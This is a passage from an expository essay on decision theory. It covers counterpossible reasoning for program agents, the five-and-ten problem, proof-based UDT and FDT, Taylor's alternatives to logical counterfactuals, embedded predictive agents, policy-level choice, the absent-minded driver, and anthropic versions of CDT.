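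*Decision-making under determinism* also describes a puzzling case for EDT. A scientist has strong evidence for a deterministic theory L, and strong evidence that L and the state of the early universe together entail that she will lower her arm. By lowering it she signals that she accepts both claims, and by raising it she signals that at least one is false. She wants her signal to be true, and it seems that she should lower her arm. But if she raises it, the two claims can't both be true, so her signal is certain to be correct, whereas if she lowers it, there is still a small chance that one of them is false. Under EDT, she should therefore raise her arm and reject what she has excellent evidence for. An evidentialist can answer that nobody who raises an arm in this case signals a falsehood. That seems a good answer if she only wants her signal to be true, but a poor one if she is supposed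 to be telling her colleagues what her evidence supported before she moved.

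## Agents that are programs: reasoning from a logically false premise

When Suzie considers the hand movement she won't make, she can suppose that the past was different or that a law of nature failed. Both suppositions are false, but neither contradicts itself. An agent that is a computer program and knows its own code has a harder problem, because a program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers. If the program returns "left", the statement that it returns "right" on the same input is logically false, and no change to the past or the laws of physics would make it true.

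A conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible is called a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015) that a decision theory for agents that are programs needs counterpossibles. Some counterpossibles seem easy to assess. Most computer scientists believe, but can't prove, that P does not equal NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Much of the internet's encryption depends on this. We can work out how that encryption would fail if P equalled NP, and the reasoning would still seem good even if someone proved that P does not equal NP.

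Ordinary logic can't separate good counterpossibles from bad ones, because anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). Once a program has proved that it won't return "right", it can prove anything about what would happen if it did.

### Five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use this choice, the five-and-ten problem, to show how an agent that reasons about its own code can go wrong. They describe two programs. The universe, U, pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent, A, knows both programs and spends a long but limited time searching for a proof of some statement of the form:

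"If A takes 5, then U pays x, and if A takes 10, then U pays y."

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If A finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the search is long enough, A always takes the $5, even though there should be no such proof to find, since taking $5 doesn't pay more than taking $10.

The explanation uses Löb's theorem, which concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms are strong enough to describe what programs do and what the axioms themselves can prove. By Löb's theorem, such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. So to show that P is provable, it is enough to show that the system can prove this conditional.

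Let P be the statement "if A takes 5, then U pays 5, and if A takes 10, then U pays 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then A finds a proof of it, given enough time.
2. According to P, taking 5 pays more than taking 10, so A takes the $5.
3. U then pays 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because A doesn't take 10 and ordinary logic counts a conditional with a false "if" part as true.
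4. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning relies only on the code of A and U, so the formal system can carry it out too.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. A finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Everything A has proved is true, including the claim that if it takes the $10 bill, it gets nothing. A's mistake is using that claim to estimate what the bill is worth, when the claim is true only because A doesn't take the bill. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because it only makes A more likely to find the proof.

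People also say strange things about acts they know they won't perform. Someone about to take the $10 might say that she would have to be blind to take the $5. Her absurd prediction does her no harm because it is about the worse option, whereas the program's is about the better one.

The failure depends partly on how A searches for proofs. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof of what both acts pay, starting with the shortest, and takes the better act. This agent takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But if someone replaces U with a program that pays the same amounts and is much harder to analyse, the genuine proof becomes longer and the spurious one hardly changes. The agent then finds the spurious proof first.

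### Adding uncertainty

Some uncertainty about its own acts helps a follower of EDT, because the probability of an outcome given an act is undefined when the act has probability zero. But uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the probability is sensible, so it isn't enough to reply that no real agent is certain of what it will do.

Yudkowsky and Soares show this with a choice between $1 and $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will strike the agent's brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If that happens, she must pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. Suppose she follows EDT and believes that she almost always takes the $1. Given that she takes the $100, a ray has almost certainly struck her, so she expects a net loss of $900 from taking it. She therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief about herself and keeps her low estimate of the better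 act accurate, as in the five-and-ten problem.

Uncertainty about the situation doesn't remove the spurious proof either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when reasoning about that case.

They also consider making the agent try each act occasionally, which is called epsilon-exploration. If the agent faces similar choices often enough, it will eventually take the $10 and find out what it pays. For this to work, the agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing general from them. One way to ensure this is to require the agent to do something else whenever it becomes too sure what it will do.

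Random exploration solves the five-and-ten problem, but it teaches the agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, interviewed by an excellent judge of character. The applicant might gain from a single random theft, which the interviewer can't foresee, but wouldn't get the job if they had a settled willingness to steal. An agent that learned about stealing from its random thefts would therefore overestimate the value of a policy of stealing.

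### Starting from the best outcome

A different way of searching for proofs avoids the trap in the five-and-ten problem. Soares and Fallenstein call it proof-based UDT. The algorithm takes a description of the agent's program, A, and of an environment, E, which is a program that contains A and computes an outcome. It then works as follows:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the available acts and check whether Peano arithmetic proves "if A returns this act, then E returns this outcome".
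3. Return the first act for which there is a proof.
4. If there is no proof for any act and outcome, return the first act in alphabetical order.

Soares and Fallenstein apply the algorithm to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the same program. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The algorithm first looks for a proof that cooperating or defecting yields 3 and finds none. It then looks for a proof that cooperating yields 2. This proof exists because both copies run the same program, so the algorithm cooperates. Nobody has to tell it where its copy is, because a proof about E covers every place where E runs A.

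No computer could run this algorithm, because step 2 requires determining whether a proof of any length exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best act rather than a practical method.

A more serious problem appears when someone uses the algorithm to evaluate the options of a different program. Suppose the acts High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and that program always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Med. By the principle of explosion, it also proves that if the program returned Med, the outcome would be worth 3. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it outputs Med as the best act.

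Yet Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that the algorithm is safe when it evaluates itself. Suppose Peano arithmetic could prove that the agent won't return a certain act. It could then also prove that if the agent returns that act, it gets the best outcome on the list. Since the algorithm starts with the best outcome, it would return either that act or one it checked earlier that also provably leads to the best outcome. Returning the ruled-out act would contradict the proof, so it must return the earlier one. Therefore, either the agent gets the best outcome, or arithmetic doesn't rule out any of its acts and none of the proofs it finds relies on a premise that arithmetic can refute.

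In the five-and-ten problem, then, a proof that the agent won't take the $10 would be a reason for it to take the $10. By the principle of explosion, anything follows from the false premise that it takes the $10, including a high payoff. But this doesn't mean that the algorithm has found the right counterfactuals. It treats the same kind of empty conditional as evidence that an act is excellent, and it chooses well because its search order keeps such conditionals from misleading it. Without that protection, they can mislead a program into always returning Low.

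The algorithm also needs a proof that some act leads to a definite outcome. There may be no such proof if other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do, because Peano arithmetic may be too weak to settle the matter. There is usually none if the environment involves chance. The agent would then have to know the probability of each outcome given that its program returns a certain act. That condition is logically false for every act except the one the program does return. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if a program returned something other than what it returns, and what else would change as a result. They concede that these questions may not be meaningful.

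### Setting the output of the procedure

Soares and Fallenstein's other formalisation uses a graph in which the agent's algorithm has its own variable, with an arrow to every physical act that the algorithm determines. For each available act, the agent sets this variable to that act, recomputes everything that depends on it and records the expected utility. A follower of CDT who uses Pearl's method instead sets the variable for her physical act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, the algorithm's variable has arrows to both copies' acts, so setting it to "cooperate" gives the agent 2 and setting it to "defect" gives it 1.

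The method also handles opponents who are not exact copies, given the right graph. Suppose the opponent makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Then cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

Soares and Fallenstein credit the underlying idea to Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who arrived at it independently. Dai's theory was UDT, and Yudkowsky's, set out in 2010, was timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT. Yudkowsky argued that someone could consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke when a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Suppose a follower of CDT can bind herself in advance to take one box, and can separately bind herself not to smoke. She would accept the first commitment, because making it before the predictor forecasts her choice makes a full box much more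 likely. She would refuse the second, because it does nothing to prevent cancer. So the two problems differ in a way that matters even by CDT's standards.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too, though neither affects the other. They call this subjunctive dependence, meaning that the behaviour of both depends on the same mathematical function. If both calculators are also pink, that is mere correlation, because buying a green one instead would not change the colour of the other. An accurate predictor's prediction is related to the agent's choice as one calculator's answer is to the other's, while the lesion's relation to her choice is more like the shared colour.

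FDT's formula differs from CDT's mainly in which variable the agent sets:

- CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]
- FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a)]

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed. E[V | …] is the expected utility under the stated conditions, and "do" stands for Pearl's operation of setting a variable. In the second formula, the expression in quotation marks names a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of her own procedure. She can have this variable without yet knowing its value, just as she can write "the sum of 6288 and 1048" before adding them up. The formula can safely refer to itself because a standard theorem guarantees that programs can contain descriptions of themselves. The two formulas also treat observations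 differently, but this does not matter in the standard Newcomb's problem.

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the procedure's output to the agent's act and to the predictor's forecast, and from the forecast to the contents of the opaque box. The act and the contents together determine the payoff. If the agent sets the output to "one box", she takes one box and the opaque box has a 99% chance of being full, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Setting the output to "two boxes" lowers that chance to 1% and the expected payoff to $11,000, so she takes one box.

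EDT gives the same two figures by conditioning on the act. A follower of EDT who is already certain that she will take one box can't calculate the value of taking two, but a follower of FDT can, because she can set a variable to a value that had zero probability. This also explains why the follower of FDT doesn't change her mind when she becomes almost sure that she is a one-boxer and that the box is full. If she imagines taking both boxes, she has to imagine her procedure returning "two boxes", which also changes the forecast. In the choice between $1 and $100, she takes the $100, because cosmic rays don't depend on what her procedure returns.

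### Where the graph comes from

Ideally, FDT would include an operation that takes any logical statement and computes what the world would be like if that statement were true. Yudkowsky and Soares say it isn't clear how to define such an operation. Their formula instead takes the graph as an input, so whoever draws the graph has already decided what would follow from the logically false premise.

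Pearl explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but in 2017 nobody had a comparable account of how to infer subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares called this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and left open whether Pearl's framework could solve it. Experiments seem to offer little help, because a researcher can turn on a sprinkler to see whether the grass gets wet, but cannot make a program return a different output on the same input to see what else changes.

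Soares and Fallenstein had already divided the problem into two parts. An agent must first recognise where its own algorithm appears in the world, even if a copy is in a different programming language or has disguised code. It must then determine how a change to one algorithm's output affects other algorithms. The effect is clear for a program that copies the agent's act 80% of the time, but much less clear for an algorithm that tends to give the same output as the agent's without referring to it, or for another agent that relies on a rough model of the first.

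Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. The agent doesn't need a complete theory of counterpossibles. It only needs to know how a forecast of its act would differ if its procedure returned something else, and people often work this out in practice.

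The second point is better. Mathematicians don't know whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so both possibilities are still open to them, whereas an agent that has proved what its program returns has ruled out the alternatives. In Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, though, the story makes the graph fairly obvious, and FDT gives definite advice. Outside such stories, the quality of FDT's advice depends on someone's judgement about where the graph's arrows should go.

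### Doing without logically impossible worlds

Jessica Taylor, a decision theorist who writes on LessWrong, thinks it is a mistake to look for a theory of logically impossible worlds. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, she imagines someone who learns that she is a robot and that her source code is A. The robot chooses act X over act Y. Later she runs A with the same inputs and finds that it returns X, but she still feels that she could have taken Y. If she could have, there should be a possible world in which A returns Y, but no such world is logically coherent. Taylor argues that reasoning about such a world eventually leads to a contradiction.

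Taylor's first alternative, which she calls counterfactual nonrealism, is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before the robot acts, it doesn't know which act it will take, so it can ask what each act would guarantee and choose accordingly. Proof-based UDT works roughly this way. After the robot acts, it can work out that A returns X, and every conditional that begins "if the robot takes Y" is then vacuously true, because the robot didn't take Y.

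The robot can therefore make decisions without any facts about impossible worlds, but those decisions become hard to judge. An act may be open from her point of view but not from that of an observer with a faster computer. Taylor regards this relativism as the view's main problem. The relativism is awkward in the five-and-ten problem, where we want to say that the program that took $5 would have got $10 by taking the other bill. The view also doesn't prevent spurious proofs. If the robot becomes sure of her act before she takes it, she can prove that the alternative would be terrible.

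One commenter thought that conditional probabilities would suit nonrealism better than the conditionals of ordinary logic. These probabilities would have to be basic, rather than ratios of other probabilities, so that they could have values even for acts the agent is sure she won't perform. The commenter claimed that a procedure like EDT could then solve the five-and-ten problem. Treating the probabilities as basic avoids division by zero, but something other than the ratio must then determine what they should be.

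Taylor's second alternative is to let the source code change with the policy. The robot took X after seeing that her code was A. A robot that would take Y in that situation has a different policy, and the same code can't produce two different policies. So if she had been disposed to take Y, her code would have been different, say B, and she would have seen B when she looked. According to Taylor, the original story goes wrong because it changes the act but keeps the observation of A. Once the observation changes too, the imagined world is coherent. A proof that A returns X is then not a problem, because it has no bearing on what would happen to a robot whose code is B.

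This is a timeless counterfactual applied to code. The code the robot sees now depends on what she would do later, so using this counterfactual requires giving up the assumption that what an agent sees depends only on what it did earlier. Taylor thinks this counterfactual leads most naturally to UDT, which evaluates whole policies.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea and rejected it. In that version, the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, rather than if her actual function returned a different output. They object that the predictor has forecast the output of her actual function. To keep the forecast accurate, she would have to imagine that predictors of that function treat it as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible premise. This objection works well for a twin, who still runs the original program when the agent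 imagines running another. It seems weaker for a predictor who scans whoever turns up, because if the agent had different code, the predictor would have scanned that code.

### Which other program?

A reader objected to Taylor that many programs would make the robot take Y, and nothing determines which one to imagine. Taylor agreed. She said the choice of program often makes no difference, and sometimes one can consider a whole family of programs, but theoretical problems remain. Leong's timeless counterfactuals face the same difficulty.

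Another reader suggested a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. This small edit is the programming counterpart of Lewis's local miracle. It gives a definite answer, and Taylor accepted it as one version of her proposal. But she also thought that many ways of changing the code, including inserting special cases, were "stupid", and that an environment could punish them.

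If the edit isn't small, the imagined world may differ greatly from the actual one. One commenter on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* imagined an agent who faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly and has learned that going left always pays 10. To consider going right, the agent must imagine a program that goes right despite that experience. Perhaps such programs mostly exist in worlds where this problem hardly ever arises and going right pays 100. The agent would then go right to get a reward that isn't available in its own world.

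The commenter made this more precise using programs with a built-in exception. After at least N turns, such a program goes right if it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. Suppose one in ten of the worlds containing these programs is far richer than the actual world. By around N = 10, one of these programs will probably be in a very rich world. The agent copies that program, because behaving differently would show that the agent doesn't live in that world. The agent therefore never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time. The commenter admitted to "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent would reason.

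Taylor replied that the other approach is stranger still. If a program maximises a certain payoff, it is easier to imagine the agent having different code than to imagine that program choosing the act with the lower payoff. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection that the payoff in another program's world may be irrelevant to this decision. Taylor expected her proposal to have a lot in common with EDT, since both treat an act as a sign of what sort of agent one is. If so, it will also have trouble with cases like the lesion.

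She later became less confident in it, after modelling the five-and-ten problem in linear logic, where using a premise uses it up. From a single starting state, one can construct a proof in which the agent takes the $5 or one in which it takes the $10, but no single proof in which it takes both. In her model, the agent can connect its act with its program's output only after acting, so it can't use its code to rule out an option beforehand. This made her less worried about nonrealism. She became more worried about letting the code depend on the policy, because that requires a collection of deterministic universes instead of one. She moved back towards her first alternative, though still without confidence.

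### Agents that predict themselves

An agent that doesn't know its own program doesn't have to suppose anything logically false. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, November 2025) develops a mathematical theory of such agents. Standard theories of learning agents treat an agent's policy as separate from the world it makes predictions about. The agents in this paper instead consider hypotheses that each describe a whole universe, including the agent itself. They predict their own acts as well as what they will observe, and they learn about themselves from what they do.

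An agent's acts can therefore be evidence about the rest of the world. If it thinks another agent works in a similar way, its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too. It cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as reasoning in accordance with EDT. The agents don't need access to each other's source code, and nobody has to give them a graph or a measure of how similar they are.

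Their expectation of similarity comes from a preference for simple hypotheses. The most idealised agents in the paper start with a Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to universes that a shorter program can describe. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the similar agents can share much of the description. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with this prior always expects some statistical connection between its own policy and its environment. This partly answers the question of where FDT's graph comes from, since the agent can learn which other agents resemble it. But it learns only correlations, and Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to distinguish an agent's correlation with her predictor from her correlation with her lesion.

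The agent's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only if the true universe is among the hypotheses it considers. This condition is hard to meet when the universe contains other agents who are also predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues construct a set of hypotheses that meets the condition and includes every computable universe. They also prove that agents who meet the condition come close to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts correlate with other agents' acts.

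Uncertainty thus removes much of the need for counterpossibles. As long as the agent gives some probability to each act, it can condition on any of them without contradiction. But this may not be enough. In the choice between $1 and $100, the woman who feared cosmic rays predicted her own behaviour correctly and chose the best act by her own beliefs, but she still took the $1. Even if an agent's predictions about what actually happens are guaranteed to be accurate, its estimate of an act that it hardly ever performs may still be wrong.

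## How choosing a whole policy works

An agent can let the forecast vary with her choice, as EDT and FDT both do in Newcomb's problem, and still be choosing only what to do now. In policy-level choice she compares complete plans instead. The umbrella example is simple enough to show the procedure. Suppose a forecaster announces rain on half of all days and sun on the rest, and either announcement is right 80% of the time. Carrying an umbrella is worth 6 to the agent whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. To choose a policy, she works out the expected utility of all four by the beliefs she held before hearing the forecast, and picks the highest:

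| Policy | Value if she hears "rain" | Value if she hears "sun" | Prior expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Never carry | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Carry only after "rain" | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Carry only after "sun" | 2 | 6 | 4 |

She therefore adopts the policy of carrying the umbrella only after a forecast of rain. In general, let w be a complete course of events, x the observation she receives, a an act and π a policy, so that π(x) is the act that π assigns to x. The two kinds of choice are then:

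- act-level choice: perform the act a that maximises Σ P(w | x, a) · u(w)
- policy-level choice: find the policy π that maximises Σ P(w | π) · u(w), then perform π(x)

In act-level choice, x affects the probabilities, while in policy-level choice the agent compares policies first and then uses x only to look up what to do. In both formulas, the vertical bar could stand for EDT's conditional probabilities or some other way of supposing an act or a policy.

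In the umbrella example, choosing an act and choosing a policy lead to the same behaviour because a policy's expected utility is a sum with one term per forecast. Each term is the probability of that forecast times the value of the act the policy assigns to it. No term depends on what she would do after the other forecast, so she can maximise each one separately. This works whenever her policy does not affect the probability of any observation and what follows each observation depends only on her act after it. It can fail when the payoff after one observation depends on what she would have done after another, as in counterfactual mugging.

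### Dai's first version

UDT originally told agents to choose an output for the input they had received, rather than a whole policy. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a program, S, that knows its own code. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. It compares outputs by considering what would follow if it returned each of them on X. If it returned Y, every process that runs S on X would get Y, and so would every process that runs a differently written program with the same outputs. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that contains S, so an output's consequences include what happens to people and their money.

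McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule more formally. Let E be a possible history of all the programs that the agent cares about, and let U(E) be its utility. Let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that E would be the actual history if the agent returned Y on receiving X. On receiving X, the agent returns the output Y that maximises

Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition". He assumes the agent has one and leaves open how it works, because assigning probabilities to mathematical facts one hasn't yet worked out was an unsolved problem.

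This agent never updates on the input X. It uses X to identify which of its outputs it is now choosing, but it doesn't rule out histories in which it receives some other input. Dai uses an urn example to show that such an agent can still appear to learn. The urn contains five red and five white balls, which are drawn without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The agent's output after seeing "red" on the first draw affects its score only in histories where the first ball is red, and in four ninths of those the second ball is also red. The best output is therefore 4/9, the same probability that an agent would reach by updating.

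### Two copies and two letters

Dai had assumed that an agent who finds the best output for each input would end up following the best policy. In February 2010 he published a counterexample. A trustworthy being tells an agent that it has just copied the agent, and that one of the two has the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each learns its own number and has to choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

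To calculate what returning A is worth, copy 1 has to predict what copy 2 would then return. If it assumes that copy 2 would return the same letter it does, both letters appear to be worth nothing. If it assumes that copy 2 would return the opposite letter, both appear to be worth $10, and copy 1 has to break the tie. If its code breaks ties alphabetically, it returns A. Copy 2 runs the same code, so it also returns A, and neither copy gets anything.

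Dai's revised theory, UDT 1.1, has the agent set its input aside and evaluate whole mappings from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent were to implement the mapping f. The agent finds the f that maximises

Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

and then returns f(X). In this case there are four mappings:

| Output for number 1 | Output for number 2 | Each copy gets |
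|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two of the mappings succeed, so there is still a tie, and the copies have to break it in the same way. If copy 1 adopted "A for 1, B for 2" while copy 2 adopted "B for 1, A for 2", both would return A and get nothing. If each picked one of the two good mappings at random, they would succeed only half the time, no better than if each had tossed a coin to choose a letter. But because they run the same code, they go through the list in the same order and settle on the same mapping. Breaking ties identically made the copies fail in the original version because they returned the same letter, but in the revised version it makes them adopt the same mapping, which gives them different letters.

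The argument against the original version works only if the agent's mathematical intuition treats the two numbers alike. Suppose instead that the intuition predicts that copy 1 will return A and copy 2 will return B, with neither output depending on the other. Then each copy does best by returning its predicted letter, so an agent of the original kind can succeed. But whoever gave the agent this intuition must already have decided which copy should return which letter, so the agent's method of choosing hasn't solved the problem.

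The opposite difficulty arises if someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and lets it ask for $10 or $20. A predictor works out what the agent would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way, and the agent gets the money only if the two answers match. Suppose the agent sees heads, believes that it would ask for $10 after tails, and treats that as fixed. Its best choice is then to ask for $10. If it reasons the same way after tails, it always gets $10, although a policy of always asking for $20 would get it $20. It could avoid this by assuming that its two answers always match, but that assumption makes both letters look worthless in the two-copies problem. An agent that evaluates mappings doesn't need to assume anything about how its outputs are related, because each mapping specifies all of them.

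Dai claimed only that the revision works for agents with the same code and the same preferences. Two differently written programs might list the mappings in different orders and so break the tie differently. People could probably coordinate by pairing 1 with A and 2 with B, since numbers and letters have familiar orders. If the labels were a spade and a club, they could easily disagree about which comes first. Dai had hoped that agents with different preferences could reach good and fair outcomes by reasoning about the logical connections between their choices, but he concluded from the example that such reasoning could fail even between copies of the same agent.

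### The absent-minded driver

The two copies receive different numbers, so a policy can give them different instructions. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, discuss an agent whose policy can't do this because his two decisions look the same to him. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). When he reaches an exit, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

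If he could tell the exits apart, he would continue at the first, turn off at the second and get 4. As it is, he has only one possible observation, "I am at an exit". Without randomising, he has two policies, always turning off, which pays 0, and always continuing, which pays 1. He does better by leaving each decision to chance. If he continues with probability p whenever he reaches an exit, his prior expected payoff is

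(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give him 1.25. The list of policies must therefore include some that assign probabilities to acts, which makes it infinitely long. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in the decision problems they study, randomising like this can help only an agent who might face the same observation twice in one course of events without knowing it.

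The apparent paradox arises when the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. Suppose he planned to continue with probability 2/3. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips, so over many trips, three fifths of the exits he reaches are first exits. He should therefore be 3/5 confident that he is at the first. Now suppose he picks a new probability, q, of continuing at this exit and at any later one. If he is at the first exit, this is worth 4q − 3q². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q. His expected payoff is

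0.6 × (4q − 3q²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3q)

This is highest at q = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 at q = 2/3, his original plan. So he now wants to turn off more often than he planned, even though his preferences haven't changed and he hasn't learned anything, since he always knew that he would reach an exit.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that although different considerations apply when planning and when acting, there is no paradox or inconsistency. The calculation above goes wrong by letting him choose for both exits at once. When he is at the first exit, he can't decide what he will do at the second, because by then he will have forgotten this decision and will have to make another. At each exit he controls only what he does there. He should therefore assume that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit and consider only the present one:

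- turn off now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- continue now: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to change the plan. No other plan is stable. If he expected always to continue, he would think the two exits equally likely, so turning off would be worth 2 and continuing would be worth 1. If he expected always to turn off, he would be sure he was at the first exit, and continuing would be worth 4 because he would then turn off at the second.

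Both options are worth 1.6 at an exit, while the whole plan is worth only 4/3, because the first figure is an average over exits reached and the second is an average over trips. Trips on which he passes the first exit count twice in the average over exits, and only those trips are worth anything.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the result holds generally. If a forgetful agent's decisions at different times are treated as the decisions of separate people, each taking the others' behaviour as given, none of them ever has a reason to deviate from the policy that was best in advance.

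This only partly reconciles policy-level and act-level choice for the driver. Since he is indifferent at the exit, he has no reason either to follow the plan or to depart from it. If he always turned off when indifferent, he would take the first exit every time and get nothing. He needs the policy-level calculation, or an equivalent, to know that he should continue two thirds of the time.

### Wondering whether one is the prediction

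The driver's uncertainty about which exit he is at allows an act-level theory to accept the best policy. A similar uncertainty could lead a follower of CDT to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running a simulation of the agent, and the simulated agent can't tell that she is simulated. The real agent should then wonder whether she is the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's box. If she is not, taking one box costs her $1,000. With equal credence in the two, and if she cares only about what the real agent receives, one-boxing comes out ahead by

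0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate how far this idea extends. In one of their examples, a predictor that is right 75% of the time tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The agent might be the real one after heads, the real one after tails, or the simulation after tails.

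Philosophers disagree about how to divide credence in such cases. One answer, called thirding, makes the agent's credence in each situation proportional to how often she should expect to be in it. That gives 1/3 to each of the three, and the same rule gives the driver his 3/5. One-boxing is then better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. A policy-level calculation also favours one-boxing, with a prior expected payoff of $750,000 against $251,000 for two-boxing. The agent makes 1.5 decisions per game on average, counting the simulated ones, and 1.5 times one-boxing's advantage per decision is $499,000, the difference between the policies.

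These examples are easy because the forecast depends on the agent's behaviour in a simple way. Cooper and colleagues also consider twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone wakes Theodora twice and erases her memory in between, and she counts as having cooperated only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only Theodora does, and 0 if only Dorothea does. Dorothea can randomise, and she believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability

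F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea can think of Theodora as running three simulations of her at each awakening, then copying the majority with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite otherwise. This gives the same probabilities as F. There are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so by thirding she is 6/7 confident that she is a simulation.

Her best prior policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. CDT combined with these beliefs accepts that policy, in the sense that if she expects to follow it, neither act looks better than the other. But it also accepts the policy of always defecting and the policy of cooperating with a probability of about 0.36. The last of these is the worst of all her policies, worth roughly 1.7 by the prior calculation, compared with 2.2 for the best policy and 2.1 for always defecting.

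CDT with these beliefs permits a policy whenever no small shift towards any act would improve its prior expected utility, as measured by the slope at that point. The best policy always passes this test, but the worst one can pass too, because the slope can also be zero at a minimum. Cooper and colleagues therefore show that a follower of CDT *can* settle on the best policy without violating her theory, but not that she will.

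Whether suitable beliefs exist depends on F, the function that relates another agent's or predictor's behaviour to the agent's own probabilities:

- If F is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients, as in Dorothea's case, a finite number of simulations reproduces it exactly, and CDT with thirding accepts the best policy.
- If F is merely continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes. As the approximations improve, their best policies, which CDT accepts in each approximation, approach the best policies of the original problem.
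- If F is differentiable, the agent doesn't need to imagine simulations at all. She gives more credence to being a part of the environment whose behaviour responds more strongly to small changes in hers, and CDT again accepts the best policy.

The method can fail when F jumps suddenly, as it would if a predictor read the agent's probabilities and filled the box only when she was certain to take one box. In some such cases, no reasonable account of her beliefs about where she is makes CDT accept the best policy. The results also require everyone to randomise independently each time they act, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption can't be dropped. The main results cover only agents who have the same observation at every decision, so they don't show that CDT can recover policy-level choice when the agent sees something that bears on her payoff. An appendix considers an extension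 to several observations.

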